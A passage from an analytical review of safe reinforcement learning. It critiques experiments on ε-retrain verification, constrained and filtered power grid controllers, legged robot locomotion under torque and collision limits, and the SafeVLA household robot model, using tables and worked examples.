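| TRPO-Lagrangian with ε-retrain | 0.0004% | 0.007% | 0.46% |

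ε-retrain had the lower rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions are TRPO in the third area, where the rate rose from 0.8% to 1%, and TRPO-Lagrangian in the first, where it rose eightfold from a very low level. The improvement was consistent for PPO, with rates between about a third and two thirds of the original, and larger for PPO-Lagrangian. For TRPO without a cost limit, the first two areas show almost no difference. This agrees with the finding that both kinds of TRPO agent had about the same final number of collisions.

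The averages have no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A single bad run can also account for most of an average. If 49 of 50 networks had no violations in an area and the last one violated the preference in half of it, the average would be 1%, the highest rate in the table.

The choice of areas favours ε-retrain because its agents may have started many episodes in these three areas or similar ones, whereas the plain agents never started there on purpose. The test therefore measures how well retraining worked where the agent practised. It would have been useful to also test areas where the plain agents had collided, since a robot can hit obstacles elsewhere too.

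The percentages treat every combination of readings in an area as equally likely, so they don't give the chance of a collision on a trip either. Suppose a network fails only when ten particular distance readings are all in the lower half of their intervals. Those combinations fill 1/1,024 of the area, or about 0.1%. But neighbouring sensors tend to give low readings together when a robot approaches a wall, so a real robot could meet those combinations far more often than 0.1% of the time.

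Within these limits, if the tool finds that no input in an area violates the condition, the neural network will not choose a forbidden speed there, even in situations that never occurred in training. The cost curves cannot establish this. The result covers one action at a time and depends on the designer having worked out the right speeds. A comparable check for the power grid would be harder to write, because whether a line overloads depends on demand, weather and the flow of power through the other lines as well as on the neural network's output.

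Marzari and colleagues also mapped where the retrain areas of a TRPO agent lay in the first and last rounds of training. The areas were spread more evenly over the building in the last round, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent had learned to navigate. An even spread suggests that no single part of the building still caused most of the collisions. But it could also appear in an agent that collides everywhere, so interpreting the map also requires the collision counts.

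### The TurtleBot3 test

The researchers then transferred two TRPO policies, one trained with ε-retrain and one without, from the simulator to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research. They chose TRPO because the two versions performed similarly at the end of training. For each version, they selected the agent with the best verification results.

The researchers expected an agent with little experience of dangerous situations to drive straight at its goal and collide, and an agent trained with ε-retrain to take a longer, safer route. To test this, they placed the robot in several difficult situations, with its laser sensor either fully working or partly covered. Covering the sensor is a sensible test because it forces the robot to act on incomplete information, which it may rarely have met in training.

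Marzari and colleagues say the results confirmed their expectation, and they illustrate this with pictures and a video in which the plain TRPO robot collides. They do not report how many trials they ran or how many ended in a collision. The number of trials matters because a few successes are weak evidence. A robot that completes three trials without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After ten trials without a collision, the rate could still be as high as 26%.

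The TurtleBot3 test also compares only one trained agent of each kind. Agents trained by the same method can behave quite differently, which is why the simulated experiments used 50 runs. The test shows that a policy trained with ε-retrain can work on a real robot and gives an example of the behaviour the researchers hoped for, but it cannot show how much safer the method makes robots in general.

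### Replication and later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. The longer journal version, which contains the 2026 extension of the theory, again reports better sample efficiency and better adherence to the preferences in the same three fields: locomotion, power systems and navigation. It therefore does not show whether ε-retrain also helps with, for example, robot arms or larger grids.

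Anyone with the saved policies could resolve part of the uncertainty by running them from ordinary starts, without retrain areas, and comparing their returns and costs. This would show whether the grid agents were as safe in normal operation as the plain ones, and it would require no further training. The 1,600 training runs took only about 240 hours of computation on ordinary processors, so a small research group could even replicate the whole study, with random restarts added as a ninth method.

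## Power grids: keeping lines within limits

The power network in the ε-retrain experiments has six buses and six controls. A transmission grid carries power between regions at high voltage, and a controller can have tens of thousands of possible actions at a single substation. A mistake can also spread from one line to the whole grid, so a controller that ignores line limits may soon be unable to supply anyone.

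### What a grid controller can do

A controller can relieve an overloaded line by redispatching generators, lowering the output of one power station and raising that of another. It can also curtail wind or solar power. Its remaining option is to change the grid's topology, the pattern of connections between components, by disconnecting a line or splitting a substation. Splitting a substation connects some of its lines, generators and customers to one of its two buses and the rest to the other.

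The controller must always keep supply equal to demand, voltages within their permitted range and every line within its rating. Operators must also run the grid so that it survives the failure of any single component, a rule called N-1 security.

Suppose a gas plant producing 90 megawatts and a wind farm producing 120 megawatts share a substation. Two lines connect the substation to a city that needs all 210 megawatts. The short line is rated for 100 megawatts and the long line for 200. Power divides between the lines according to their impedance, the alternating-current equivalent of resistance, not their ratings. If the short line has half the impedance of the long one, it carries two thirds of the power, or 140 megawatts, which is 40% above its rating.

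### How one overload becomes a blackout

A line that stays overloaded can suffer permanent damage or disconnect. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated control tasks, disconnects a line once it has been overloaded for more than two steps of five minutes each. In the example, disconnecting the overloaded line sends all 210 megawatts through the long line, 5% more than its rating. A few steps later that line disconnects too, and the city loses its supply even though the two lines' ratings add up to 300 megawatts.

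The table compares ways to prevent this, assuming that each megawatt-hour produced in the city instead of at the distant substation costs an extra £60.

| Action | Load on short line | Load on long line | Extra cost per hour | Survives loss of either line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 140% | 35% | £0 | No |
| Split the substation | 90% | 60% | £0 | No |
| Produce 60 MW in the city | 100% | 25% | £3,600 | No |
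| Produce 110 MW in the city | 67% | 17% | £6,600 | Yes |

Splitting the substation connects the gas plant to the short line and the wind farm to the long one. This is nearly free, since the operator only has to activate switches remotely. But if the short line fails, the gas plant loses its only connection. For the grid to survive the loss of either line, the two generators together can send no more than 100 megawatts. The operator therefore has to shut down the gas plant, curtail 20 megawatts of wind power and produce 110 megawatts in the city.

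### Where safety costs money

A blackout ends the episode and all further reward, so an agent that maximises its return has a strong reason to prevent one. The conflict between safety and performance is over the cost of prevention. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that redispatch and curtailment disrupt the business of other companies. The operator may have to pay for extra fuel and compensate the owners of wind and solar farms.

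In the example, N-1 security costs £6,600 an hour, while splitting the substation removes the overload at no cost. When no line fails, both choices keep the city supplied. An agent that rarely encounters a failure in training would therefore learn to split the substation.

Survival and safety also differ when overloads are short. Because the simulator allows two overloaded steps, a controller could overload a line for ten minutes, relieve it for five and repeat this all month without a blackout. The controller would get a perfect survival score even though the line was above its rating two thirds of the time.

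### Grid2Op and its competitions

Much of the research on learned transmission control uses Grid2Op, a simulator built by France's transmission operator, RTE. Grid2Op calculates how power flows through the grid after each action. It limits how fast generators can change their output and makes the controller wait before it can reconnect a line or act on the same line again.

Grid2Op became the basis of a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes the robustness track of the 2020 competition, in which an opponent disconnected lines almost at random. Agents received 1,429 numbers per step and could choose among 59 actions on lines and 66,918 on substations. They could also adjust generators.

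Competitors often combined learning with hand-written rules. They also chose their own inputs and usually a small set of actions, and each competition used different demand and generation data, so the results do not show which learning methods were best. Marchesini and colleagues developed RL2Grid with operators in France, Britain and Germany to make such comparisons possible.

### Thousands of decisions, few of them useful

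RL2Grid has 39 basic tasks on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. Each episode lasts a month and includes about 8,000 decisions. In 32 tasks the agent changes the topology, and in the other seven it redispatches and curtails generators. Some tasks include scheduled maintenance, random line failures or batteries.

Topology control is difficult because there are so many ways to connect the components. Seven components can be split between two buses in 2⁷/2 = 64 ways, because swapping the buses changes nothing. With 17 components, there are 65,536 ways. RL2Grid's tasks range from 50 actions in the easiest to more than 73,000 in the hardest. The 50 were chosen because they kept the grid running longest in trial simulations.

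The reward combines survival, spare line capacity and economic cost:

reward = 0.1 × survival + 0.3 × line margin + 0.3 × cost term

The line margin becomes negative when lines are overloaded. The cost term is zero or negative and has a weight of 0.6 in the redispatch tasks. The reward therefore already includes the safety preference, as in the six-bus network.

Marchesini and colleagues tried three discount factors and used the lowest, 0.9. With this setting, a reward one hour ahead keeps only 28% of its value, so an agent has little incentive to prepare in the morning for the evening peak. This is a surprising choice for a task that lasts a month.

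The table shows the average share of the month that agents trained with PPO kept the grid running. All topology results are for the easiest level. The "waiting rule" takes no action while every line is below 95% of its rating. The "recovery rule" uses these periods to restore the original topology, one substation at a time.

| Grid | Topology, PPO alone | With waiting rule | With recovery rule | Redispatch, PPO alone |
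|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% | 17% |
| 36 substations, random failures | 6% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| 118 substations | 7% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| 118 substations, random failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

On the small grid, a simple rule made a decent agent nearly perfect. The rule prevents needless changes in quiet periods and focuses the agent's training on stressed grids. ε-retrain also focuses training on dangerous situations, but it has to reset the simulator to do so.

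None of the algorithms tested kept any of the larger grids running for more than 29% of the month, with or without a rule. Training stopped after 48 hours, and the agents with rules completed far fewer steps because the rules take time to compute. More training might therefore have raised their scores.

### Cost limits that made agents worse

Marchesini and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian agents on the 14-substation grid, each with one of two cost signals. The blackout signal indicates unmet demand or a grid that has split into disconnected islands, and its limit is zero. The overload signal adds a cost for every overloaded line and every line that the simulator disconnects after an overload, and its limit allows some total cost per episode. The paper's appendix reverses these limits, giving 50 for the blackout signal and zero for the overload signal, which is probably a mistake.

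The constrained agents failed to control even this small grid and still frequently exceeded their limits. They also overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to optimise.

The way the constraints count violations may have contributed. Suppose the limit is 50 overloads and an agent overloads one line every 20 steps. Over a full month, it accumulates about 400 overloads. If it causes a blackout after 1,000 steps, or three and a half days, it accumulates only 50 and meets the limit. A lower total can therefore reflect an earlier blackout instead of better control. A limit on overloads per day of operation would avoid this.

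A different weakness of the blackout signal is that it gives an agent that can't yet last the month little credit for lasting longer. An episode ends at the first blackout, so the episode's total cost is at most two and, apart from discounting, doesn't depend on when the blackout happens. The Lagrange multiplier can also never fall, as in other tasks with a limit of zero.

Both constraints are also looser than real requirements because they limit only accumulated cost. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) includes power system operation among the uses that need limits at every step. RL2Grid's designers agree that supply and connectivity need such limits, but they used accumulated costs because common learning algorithms can handle them more easily. Neither constraint covers voltage.

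### Several agents on one grid

Real grids often have several control centres, each responsible for one area. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) therefore divided the simulated grids among several agents that share a reward. The study also tested an agent that never acts, which makes it easier to judge how much the constraints reduce performance.

The table shows average survival on the 14-substation grid over two years of test data. MAPPO is a version of PPO for cooperating agents, which here control three regions.

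| Controller | Average survival | Days out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 5.0 |
| PPO, one agent | 38% | 10.6 |
| MAPPO, three agents | 79% | 22.1 |
| MAPPO with blackout limit | 19% | 5.3 |
| MAPPO with overload limit | 4% | 1.1 |
| PPO with blackout limit | 4% | 1.1 |
| PPO with overload limit | 1% | 0.3 |

The best constrained agents did about as well as no controller, and the others did much worse. Agents with the blackout limit tended to settle on a single topology change that increased spare line capacity, and then left the grid alone.

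Marchesini and colleagues call the constrained agents' compliance promising, which is hard to accept for the blackout limit. Only a blackout ends an episode early, so an average survival of 19% means at least 81% of episodes ended in one. The accumulated cost looks low because each episode can contain only one blackout. The average agent lasted about a day or less, so overloads also had little time to accumulate toward their limit.

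The waiting rule also had the opposite effect from before: average survival in training settled at about 20% with it, compared with roughly 84% for MAPPO without it. Marchesini and colleagues explain that agents in different regions need to practise sequences of coordinated changes, and the rule removes most of their opportunities to do so. On the 118-substation grid, survival stayed close to zero even for MAPPO without the rule.

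The agents did better at redispatch. On the 118-substation grid, where an episode lasts a week, doing nothing kept the grid running for 29% of the time and only reconnecting lines for 34%. MAPPO reached 58% and a single PPO agent 67%. MAPPO was ahead after three million training steps, and PPO overtook it after about ten million.

However, the reward in this task counted only spare line capacity and not the cost of redispatch, so these agents had no reason to prefer a cheap adjustment to an expensive one. The experiment shows that redispatch can more than double survival, but it does not show how much an operator would have to pay for it.

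### A filter that simulates each action

Another way to enforce line limits is a safety filter, which Malik (2026) combines with a two-level controller in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The upper level, a neural network trained with PPO, proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting a line. The lower level simulates the proposal one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its rating, in which case the controller does nothing.

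Malik trained the controllers on a 14-substation grid, then tested some of them on a larger grid without retraining. The stress test on the small grid added a forced line outage. Each cell gives the averages for steps survived (maximum 200), peak line loading and number of vetoes.

| Controller | Small grid with outage | Larger grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learning | 50 / 121% / 0 | 200 / 88% / 0 |
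| Filter only | 158 / 114% / 23.6 | 200 / 91% / 18.8 |
| Two levels, no filter | Not tested | 200 / 98% / 0 |
| Two levels with filter | 200 / 85% / 0.25 | 200 / 87% / 12.4 |

Malik concludes that plain learning is brittle. The stress test supports this for the small grid, where the plain agent lasted a quarter as long as the full system. But on the larger grid, the plain agent survived every step, and its peak loading was only one percentage point higher than the full system's. The comparison gives no margins of error, so that difference may be due to chance.

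Malik's other claim, that a filter alone is too conservative, has less support. On the small grid without outages, adding the filter to a learned policy raised average survival from 164 to 188 steps and average reward from 1,820 to 2,412. On the larger grid, peak loading was higher with the filter alone than with plain learning, whereas excessive caution would have made it lower. A high number of vetoes does not show that the rejected actions were safe. Malik also describes the filter-only controller inconsistently, sometimes as a learned policy with a filter and sometimes as random actions with one.

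The peak loading of 114% contradicts the claim that the filter guarantees safety whatever the policy proposes. In the city example, when the short line carries 140% of its rating, disconnecting it would leave the long line at 105%, so the filter vetoes the action. The controller then does nothing, and the short line stays at 140%. Vetoing an unsafe action helps only if the replacement is safer, and after an outage, doing nothing may be the worst choice.

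The episodes were also short, since 200 five-minute steps cover less than 17 hours, or about 2.5% of an RL2Grid month. Malik acknowledges that a one-step check may miss overloads that develop later and suggests simulating further ahead.

### Does architecture matter more than reward design?

Malik concludes that safety in grid control depends more on the controller's architecture than on its reward design. The experiments cannot establish this, because all the learned controllers had similar rewards and none had a cost limit. The two-level design does not explain the gains by itself either, since it had the highest peak loading of all on the larger grid when Malik removed the filter. Malik's descriptions conflict on whether the plain agent had the same actions as the two-level design on the small grid, so some of the two-level design's advantage there may come from having fewer actions to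 choose from.

The earlier benchmarks give the conclusion mixed support. In RL2Grid, the waiting rule raised PPO's survival from 74% to 99%, while cost limits made PPO fail. This favours changing the architecture over adding constraints. But a similar rule ruined the performance of the cooperating agents in MARL2GRID-TR, so an architectural change can do as much harm as a badly designed constraint.

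The best evidence for constrained training comes from a different simulator. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to schedule 54 generators on a 118-bus grid for one day, in half-hour steps. The agent decides which generators run and how much each produces. Its reward is the negative of the operating cost, and separate constraint signals measure line overloads and shortfalls in reserve, the spare generating capacity kept for unexpected events.

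PPO without safety constraints produced schedules that cost £1.58 million a day and had a 7% rate of reserve shortfalls. PPO-Lagrangian eliminated the shortfalls and reduced overloads, but its schedules cost £3.50 million a day. The table gives the rate of line overloads, including under two conditions harder than those in training.

| Condition | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
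| Line ratings reduced to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

Constrained training can therefore make a grid controller much safer, but here it more than doubled the operating cost, adding £1.92 million a day. The constrained agent was still 19% cheaper than a simple rule that keeps every generator running, which costs £4.34 million a day. Some of the added cost is probably unavoidable, because the cheap schedules relied on overloading lines. We cannot tell how much a better algorithm could save without knowing the cost of the cheapest schedule that stays within every limit.

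The outcomes may differ partly because PowerZooJax's reward covered only money, so the cost signals were the agent's only information about safety. RL2Grid's reward already favoured survival and spare line capacity, and its constraints mostly repeated those goals in a form that was harder to learn from. The scheduling episodes also had only 48 steps instead of 8,000. However, the comparison doesn't show that a Lagrangian method beats a well-chosen fixed penalty, because the plain PPO agent had no penalty for violations.

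The PowerZooJax results are not evidence against filters either. The constrained agent's overload rate of 6% is too high for a real grid, so adding a filter could still help. Nobody tested a constrained agent with a filter in the experiments described here, so Malik's ranking of architecture above reward design remains unproven.

### From simulation to the control room

The competitions encouraged agents that assist human dispatchers, according to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). In that paper's own design, regional agents propose actions and a coordinating agent chooses among them. In a control room, a person could make the final choice. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini argue that operators will need to understand a neural network's recommendations before they can accept them, and name explanation as a requirement for deployment.

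None of these experiments ran on a live transmission grid, so they do not show whether any learned controller already acts without a human operator. Marchesini and colleagues state that agents trained on MARL2GRID-TR cannot be deployed directly. They propose testing controllers first in offline simulation, then in shadow mode, where a controller receives live data and recommends actions but cannot carry them out. They also recommend safety filters before any wider use.

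Shadow mode would show how often operators agree with a controller, but someone would still have to simulate the rejected recommendations to find out what effect they would have had. Rare failures also need separate tests, because a controller could spend months in shadow mode without encountering one.

Current simulators test such failures only partly. RL2Grid's random opponent disconnects some lines in some episodes, whereas N-1 security requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component at any time. On the 118-substation grid, checking the lines alone means simulating 186 separate outages for every grid state. Real operators also cannot connect every component to every bus, and their grids can have thousands of buses.

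## Robots: locomotion, navigation and manipulation

Robotics researchers, unlike the grid researchers, often train a controller in a simulator and then run it on a real machine, so they can test whether a limit that held in the simulator still holds on the machine.

Most of these limits protect the robot. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot whose motors should apply no more than 3 newton-metres (Nm) of torque, the turning force on a joint. It also limited joint speed and how hard each foot hit the ground, and prohibited knee and body collisions, which might destroy the robot. Other limits protect the surroundings. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained household robots that should leave unrelated objects undisturbed. The paper adds that a robot near people should limit its speed and torque to avoid distressing them. However,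 neither paper measured how close a robot came to a person, so their results do not cover this last preference.

### Why robots learn in simulators

Elnagdi points out that failures engineers may accept in simulation are intolerable on a physical robot. Training in simulation is also much faster. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for about two billion steps in total, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor. A real robot, at 50 steps per second, would need 15 months of walking to take as many steps. The race cars discussed earlier learned directly on hardware, but they needed a safe policy to start from.

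No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so engineers vary the simulator's physics at random during training. This technique, called domain randomisation, teaches the policy to cope with many slightly different robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) varied motor and ground friction, foot shape, control delay and sensor noise.

### How a limit can fail on hardware

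Suppose a simulated robot climbs a step using 2.9 Nm of knee torque, just below the joint's limit of 3 Nm. If the real robot is 5% heavier, it may need about 3.05 Nm. Constrained training makes such narrow margins likely whenever more force or speed increases reward, because the policy with the highest return then operates at the limit.

The network that runs on the robot may also differ from the one that learned the limits. Kim and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network with constraints, using information available only in simulation, such as ground friction. They then trained a "student" network to imitate the teacher using readings from the robot's own sensors. Only the student runs on the real robot, and its training does not directly penalise violations, so a small copying error can take a joint past a limit that the teacher stayed within.

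Kim and colleagues checked whether the limits held by recording about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo, a four-legged robot, on outdoor routes. The table gives the share of joint readings outside the permitted range.

| Preference | Limit | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speed | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Joint torque | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

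All three hardware figures were well below the limit. Two were lower than in simulation, while the third, torque violations, doubled from a very low level. A policy can meet its constraint and still overload a motor. Summed over the robot's 12 joints, 0.2% of 25 minutes is 36 seconds outside the torque range, and the limit would have allowed seven and a half minutes.

The terrain also differed between simulation and hardware, so the move to hardware may not be the only cause of the changes. The robot's sensors could not directly check several other constraints, including contact between its body and the ground. Kim and colleagues give no comparable hardware figures for a controller trained without constraints, so we do not know how much the constraints reduced violations on the real robot.

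### Eleven constraints and three rewards

Designers of walking controllers usually combine many reward terms. Kim and colleagues list earlier controllers that use 6 to 14 terms, and say that tuning the weights often takes several months. They kept only three terms, which reward the robot for following velocity commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints.

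Six of these constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its range or the body touching the ground. The other five limit an average, such as how fast the feet slip. These limits are easier to choose than reward weights because most have a physical meaning. A designer can require a foot clearance of 7 centimetres or copy a motor's limits from the robot's description file.

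To enforce the constraints, Kim and colleagues adapted an existing method that adds a logarithmic barrier for each one:

objective = return + (1/t) × sum of log(limit − cost)

Here t is a fixed number that sets how sharply the barrier rises. The logarithm falls faster as cost approaches the limit. With t = 100, a small increase in cost has a penalty weight of 0.1 when cost is 0.1 below the limit, but a weight of 10 when it is 0.001 below. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit.

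An untrained robot violates many constraints, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The method therefore sets a temporary limit slightly above the robot's current cost. As the robot improves, the method lowers this limit to the one the designer chose.

The barrier can also leave a margin for errors in the simulator. The limit allowed joint angles to be outside their range in 2.5% of simulated readings. The actual share was 0.4% at t = 10, 1.5% at t = 100 and 2.3% at t = 1,000. The robot followed commands less well at t = 10 than at t = 100, and at t = 1,000 it broke a separate limit on unwanted body movement. P3O, a competing method that ignores cost once the robot is within its limits, ended exactly at 2.5%. Designers who distrust their simulator can therefore lower t, giving up some task reward for a wider margin.

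### Was the comparison equal?

The constrained controller followed velocity commands less accurately than a controller with twelve reward terms and no constraints, but nearly all of the difference came from the formulas used to reward accuracy rather than the safety constraints. Its average error was 0.498, compared with 0.359 for the reward-only controller. When Kim and colleagues gave the constrained controller the same formula and readjusted its weights, its error fell to 0.367, and it used slightly less torque than the reward-only controller.

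After laborious tuning, the reward-only controller also stayed within Raibo's physical limits. For a single robot, the main benefit of constraints may therefore be that they save the engineer work rather than make the robot safer.

Kim and colleagues illustrated this benefit with a simpler task, in which a robot had to trot forward without slipping or touching the ground with its body. They needed nine rounds of adjustment with reward weights but only three with constraints. An engineer with a better first guess might have finished sooner with weights, because the early rounds went to raising one weight from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. The same people also ran both procedures, knowing which one they hoped would do better. The example shows why constraints can be easier to set, but it isn't a fair measure of the time saved.

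In a test on a second robot, the two methods received more nearly equal tuning effort. Kim and colleagues tuned both methods on Raibo, then trained controllers for Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They kept the same reward weights, apart from an automatic correction for the robot's mass. The constrained controller followed commands about as well as on Raibo, while the reward-only controller did much worse. The new robot changed the sizes of its reward terms and upset the balance between them. More tuning might have fixed this, so the test shows how well the settings transfer rather than how well each method can perform at its best.

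Kim and colleagues used the constrained method to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kilograms. They changed only one of the three reward weights between robots, but also adjusted some limits to suit each robot's size and shape. The physical Raibo robot ran across grass at 2 metres per second and climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. They describe the climbing speed as roughly double that in an earlier study, but that study used a different robot, so the gain may come partly from the hardware.

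### Discounting the future after a violation

Chane-Sane and colleagues enforce limits in a simpler way. Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), treats each violation as a chance that the robot will earn nothing more. For one constraint, the chance is

δ = p × (size of the violation ÷ typical size of the largest recent violations)

The ratio is at most 1, and p is the highest chance the designer allows. The training algorithm multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can still learn how to recover.

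Suppose the torque limit is 3 Nm and the robot applies 3.3 Nm. If the largest recent violations were typically 1.2 Nm and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.3/1.2 = 0.0625. An expected future reward of 100 points would fall by about 6. If the robot repeats the violation for ten steps, the reward that follows is reduced to 52% of its value.

A fixed penalty deducts the same number of points regardless of how much future reward the robot could collect. With CaT, the loss grows with future reward, so the designer does not have to rebalance the penalty whenever the task reward changes. But when little future reward remains, the loss does little to discourage violations. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the one with the largest δ counts, so a smaller second violation adds no further loss. The rewards must also never be negative, as in the lunar example from the section on penalties.

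Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for body contact, knee contact and hard footfalls. For most other limits, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which let the robot explore first and follow the limits more strictly later. In simulation on flat ground, CaT achieved a reward of 683, and at least one joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time.

Two stricter versions earned no reward. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other set p to 1 for every constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot with more than 60 constraints always violates at least one, so under the first version it never receives a reward to learn from.

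CaT also outperformed a version of P3O, which earned 593 points and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time. Both methods had the same amount of training, but this comparison is less certain because Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote the P3O version themselves and had to turn two constraints back into rewards before it would learn reliably. When Kim and colleagues tested P3O on Raibo, it had almost no torque violations, so it does not always perform this badly.

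### Solo-12 on an obstacle course

The hardware test had four obstacles: stairs climbed forwards, the same stairs climbed sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each method had four separately trained policies, and each policy attempted every obstacle ten times. The table gives the success rate, followed by the share of time that at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

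| Obstacle | CaT, speed as reward | CaT, speed as constraint | CaT, style rules always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

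The first version rewards the robot for following the commanded speed, while the second treats a deviation from that speed as one more violation. On average, the second version succeeded more often but broke the torque limit more than three times as much. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it was more likely to try unsafe movements to keep up its speed.

The second version's gain in success came almost entirely from the sideways stairs, so the results do not clearly show a general trade-off between safety and success. On the other three obstacles, each version succeeded in about 92% of attempts, but the second still had more than three times as many violations. On the sideways stairs, the first version often did not attempt the climb. This may partly explain its low violation rate there, since a robot standing still needs little torque.

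The third version shows that an extra rule can reduce both success and safety. Style rules, such as keeping the body level, make the robot walk naturally on flat ground, and the other two versions drop them on rough terrain. In the third version, Chane-Sane and colleagues applied them everywhere, so the robot had to keep its body level while climbing, which conflicts with the task. It failed most attempts and exceeded its torque limit more often.

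The hardware results do not include P3O or a controller trained without constraints, so they cannot show how much CaT improved safety on the real robot. The robot also had unusually good information about the ground, because it received a map based on outside cameras and the known layout of the course rather than building one with its own sensors.

### Navigation: how much caution to keep

Elnagdi trained teams of robots to navigate in formation, using a predictive safety filter that prevented collisions during training. The controller also worked on larger teams and on physical robots without retraining.

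A safety filter's margins can be too wide for the robot to do its task. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. They used a barrier function with four adjustable settings. One sets how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, another allows for imperfect walking, and two allow for errors in the measured position of obstacles. When they calculated the last two from worst-case assumptions, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress.

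Human preferences therefore determined the settings. In each round, the robot tried three combinations of settings, and a person compared the results and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm used these answers to estimate which combinations the person would like, and mostly avoided those it predicted the person would label unsafe. This took 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. The final settings let the robot walk between the obstacles, though there were minor safety violations in simulation.

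This is an early case of people choosing the balance between caution and performance by watching a robot instead of setting a weight. It is not reinforcement learning, because the robot did not use reward to learn how to walk or which route to take.

However, people may prefer a weaker guarantee than they realise. In the theory behind the filter, the distance by which a disturbed robot may enter the unsafe region is proportional to

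1 / (φ × α)

where α is the setting for approach speed and φ is the allowance for imperfect walking. The preferred values were α = 4 and φ = 0.6 in the laboratory, and α = 5 and φ = 0.1 on grass. For a disturbance of the same size, the outdoor settings therefore permit an intrusion almost five times as large. Grass would probably disturb the robot more than a laboratory floor, so we might have expected the person to ask for more protection there. They had seen only nine outdoor runs, which may have included no serious disturbance.

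The comparison with the worst-case settings also leaves out intermediate settings. One worst-case value was almost ten times the largest value in the search range. The experiment shows that the preferred settings worked better than an extreme, but not that choosing settings from a person's preferences works better than having an engineer simply reduce the worst-case margins.

### Robots that follow instructions

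Household robots have a harder task because they must work out what to do from camera images and a written instruction. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that maps these images and instructions to robot actions. To make SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues took SPOC, a model that had learned from millions of recorded images of expert behaviour, and trained it further in simulated houses with a Lagrangian method.

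The robot's three tasks were to find an object, pick one up, and fetch one from another room. The experiments used two cost signals. The object cost is 1 for each step in which the robot moves or turns one object too far, and 2 if it disturbs several. The robot cost is 1 for each step in which the robot collides with something that could damage it.

The table compares SafeVLA with SPOC and with FLaRe, a method that improves such a model through reinforcement learning but ignores safety. The "penalty" column shows results for FLaRe with cost subtracted from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average total cost per episode. For SPOC, the table uses a version with the highest success rate among those without extra information.

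| Task | SPOC | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 58% / 14.6 | 82% / 12.4 | 75% / 4.8 | 87% / 1.9 |
| Pick up | 88% / 6.1 | 91% / 7.1 | 92% / 7.5 | 93% / 0.4 |
| Fetch | 14% / 32.4 | 61% / 43.4 | 45% / 18.2 | 64% / 8.1 |

In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost and 3.85% more success than the best earlier method. The gain in success is relative and amounts to about three percentage points. A separate robustness table in the 2025 preprint lists somewhat higher costs for SafeVLA, 1.2 for picking up and 9.0 for fetching, but these are still far below FLaRe's.

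All the methods were tested on the same three tasks, but they were not tuned equally. Zhang and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 1 for every task, while SafeVLA adjusted its multipliers during training. On the pick-up task, the penalty did not reduce total cost. Spoor and colleagues found that a well-chosen fixed weight can match an automatic one on some tasks, so a tuned penalty might have come closer to SafeVLA's results. The results table also does not show how much training each method had, and extra training could raise both success and safety.

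SafeVLA's cost limit was 20% of the cost that FLaRe had reached. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other limits on the finding task:

| Limit, as share of FLaRe's cost | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 82.2% | 1.2 |

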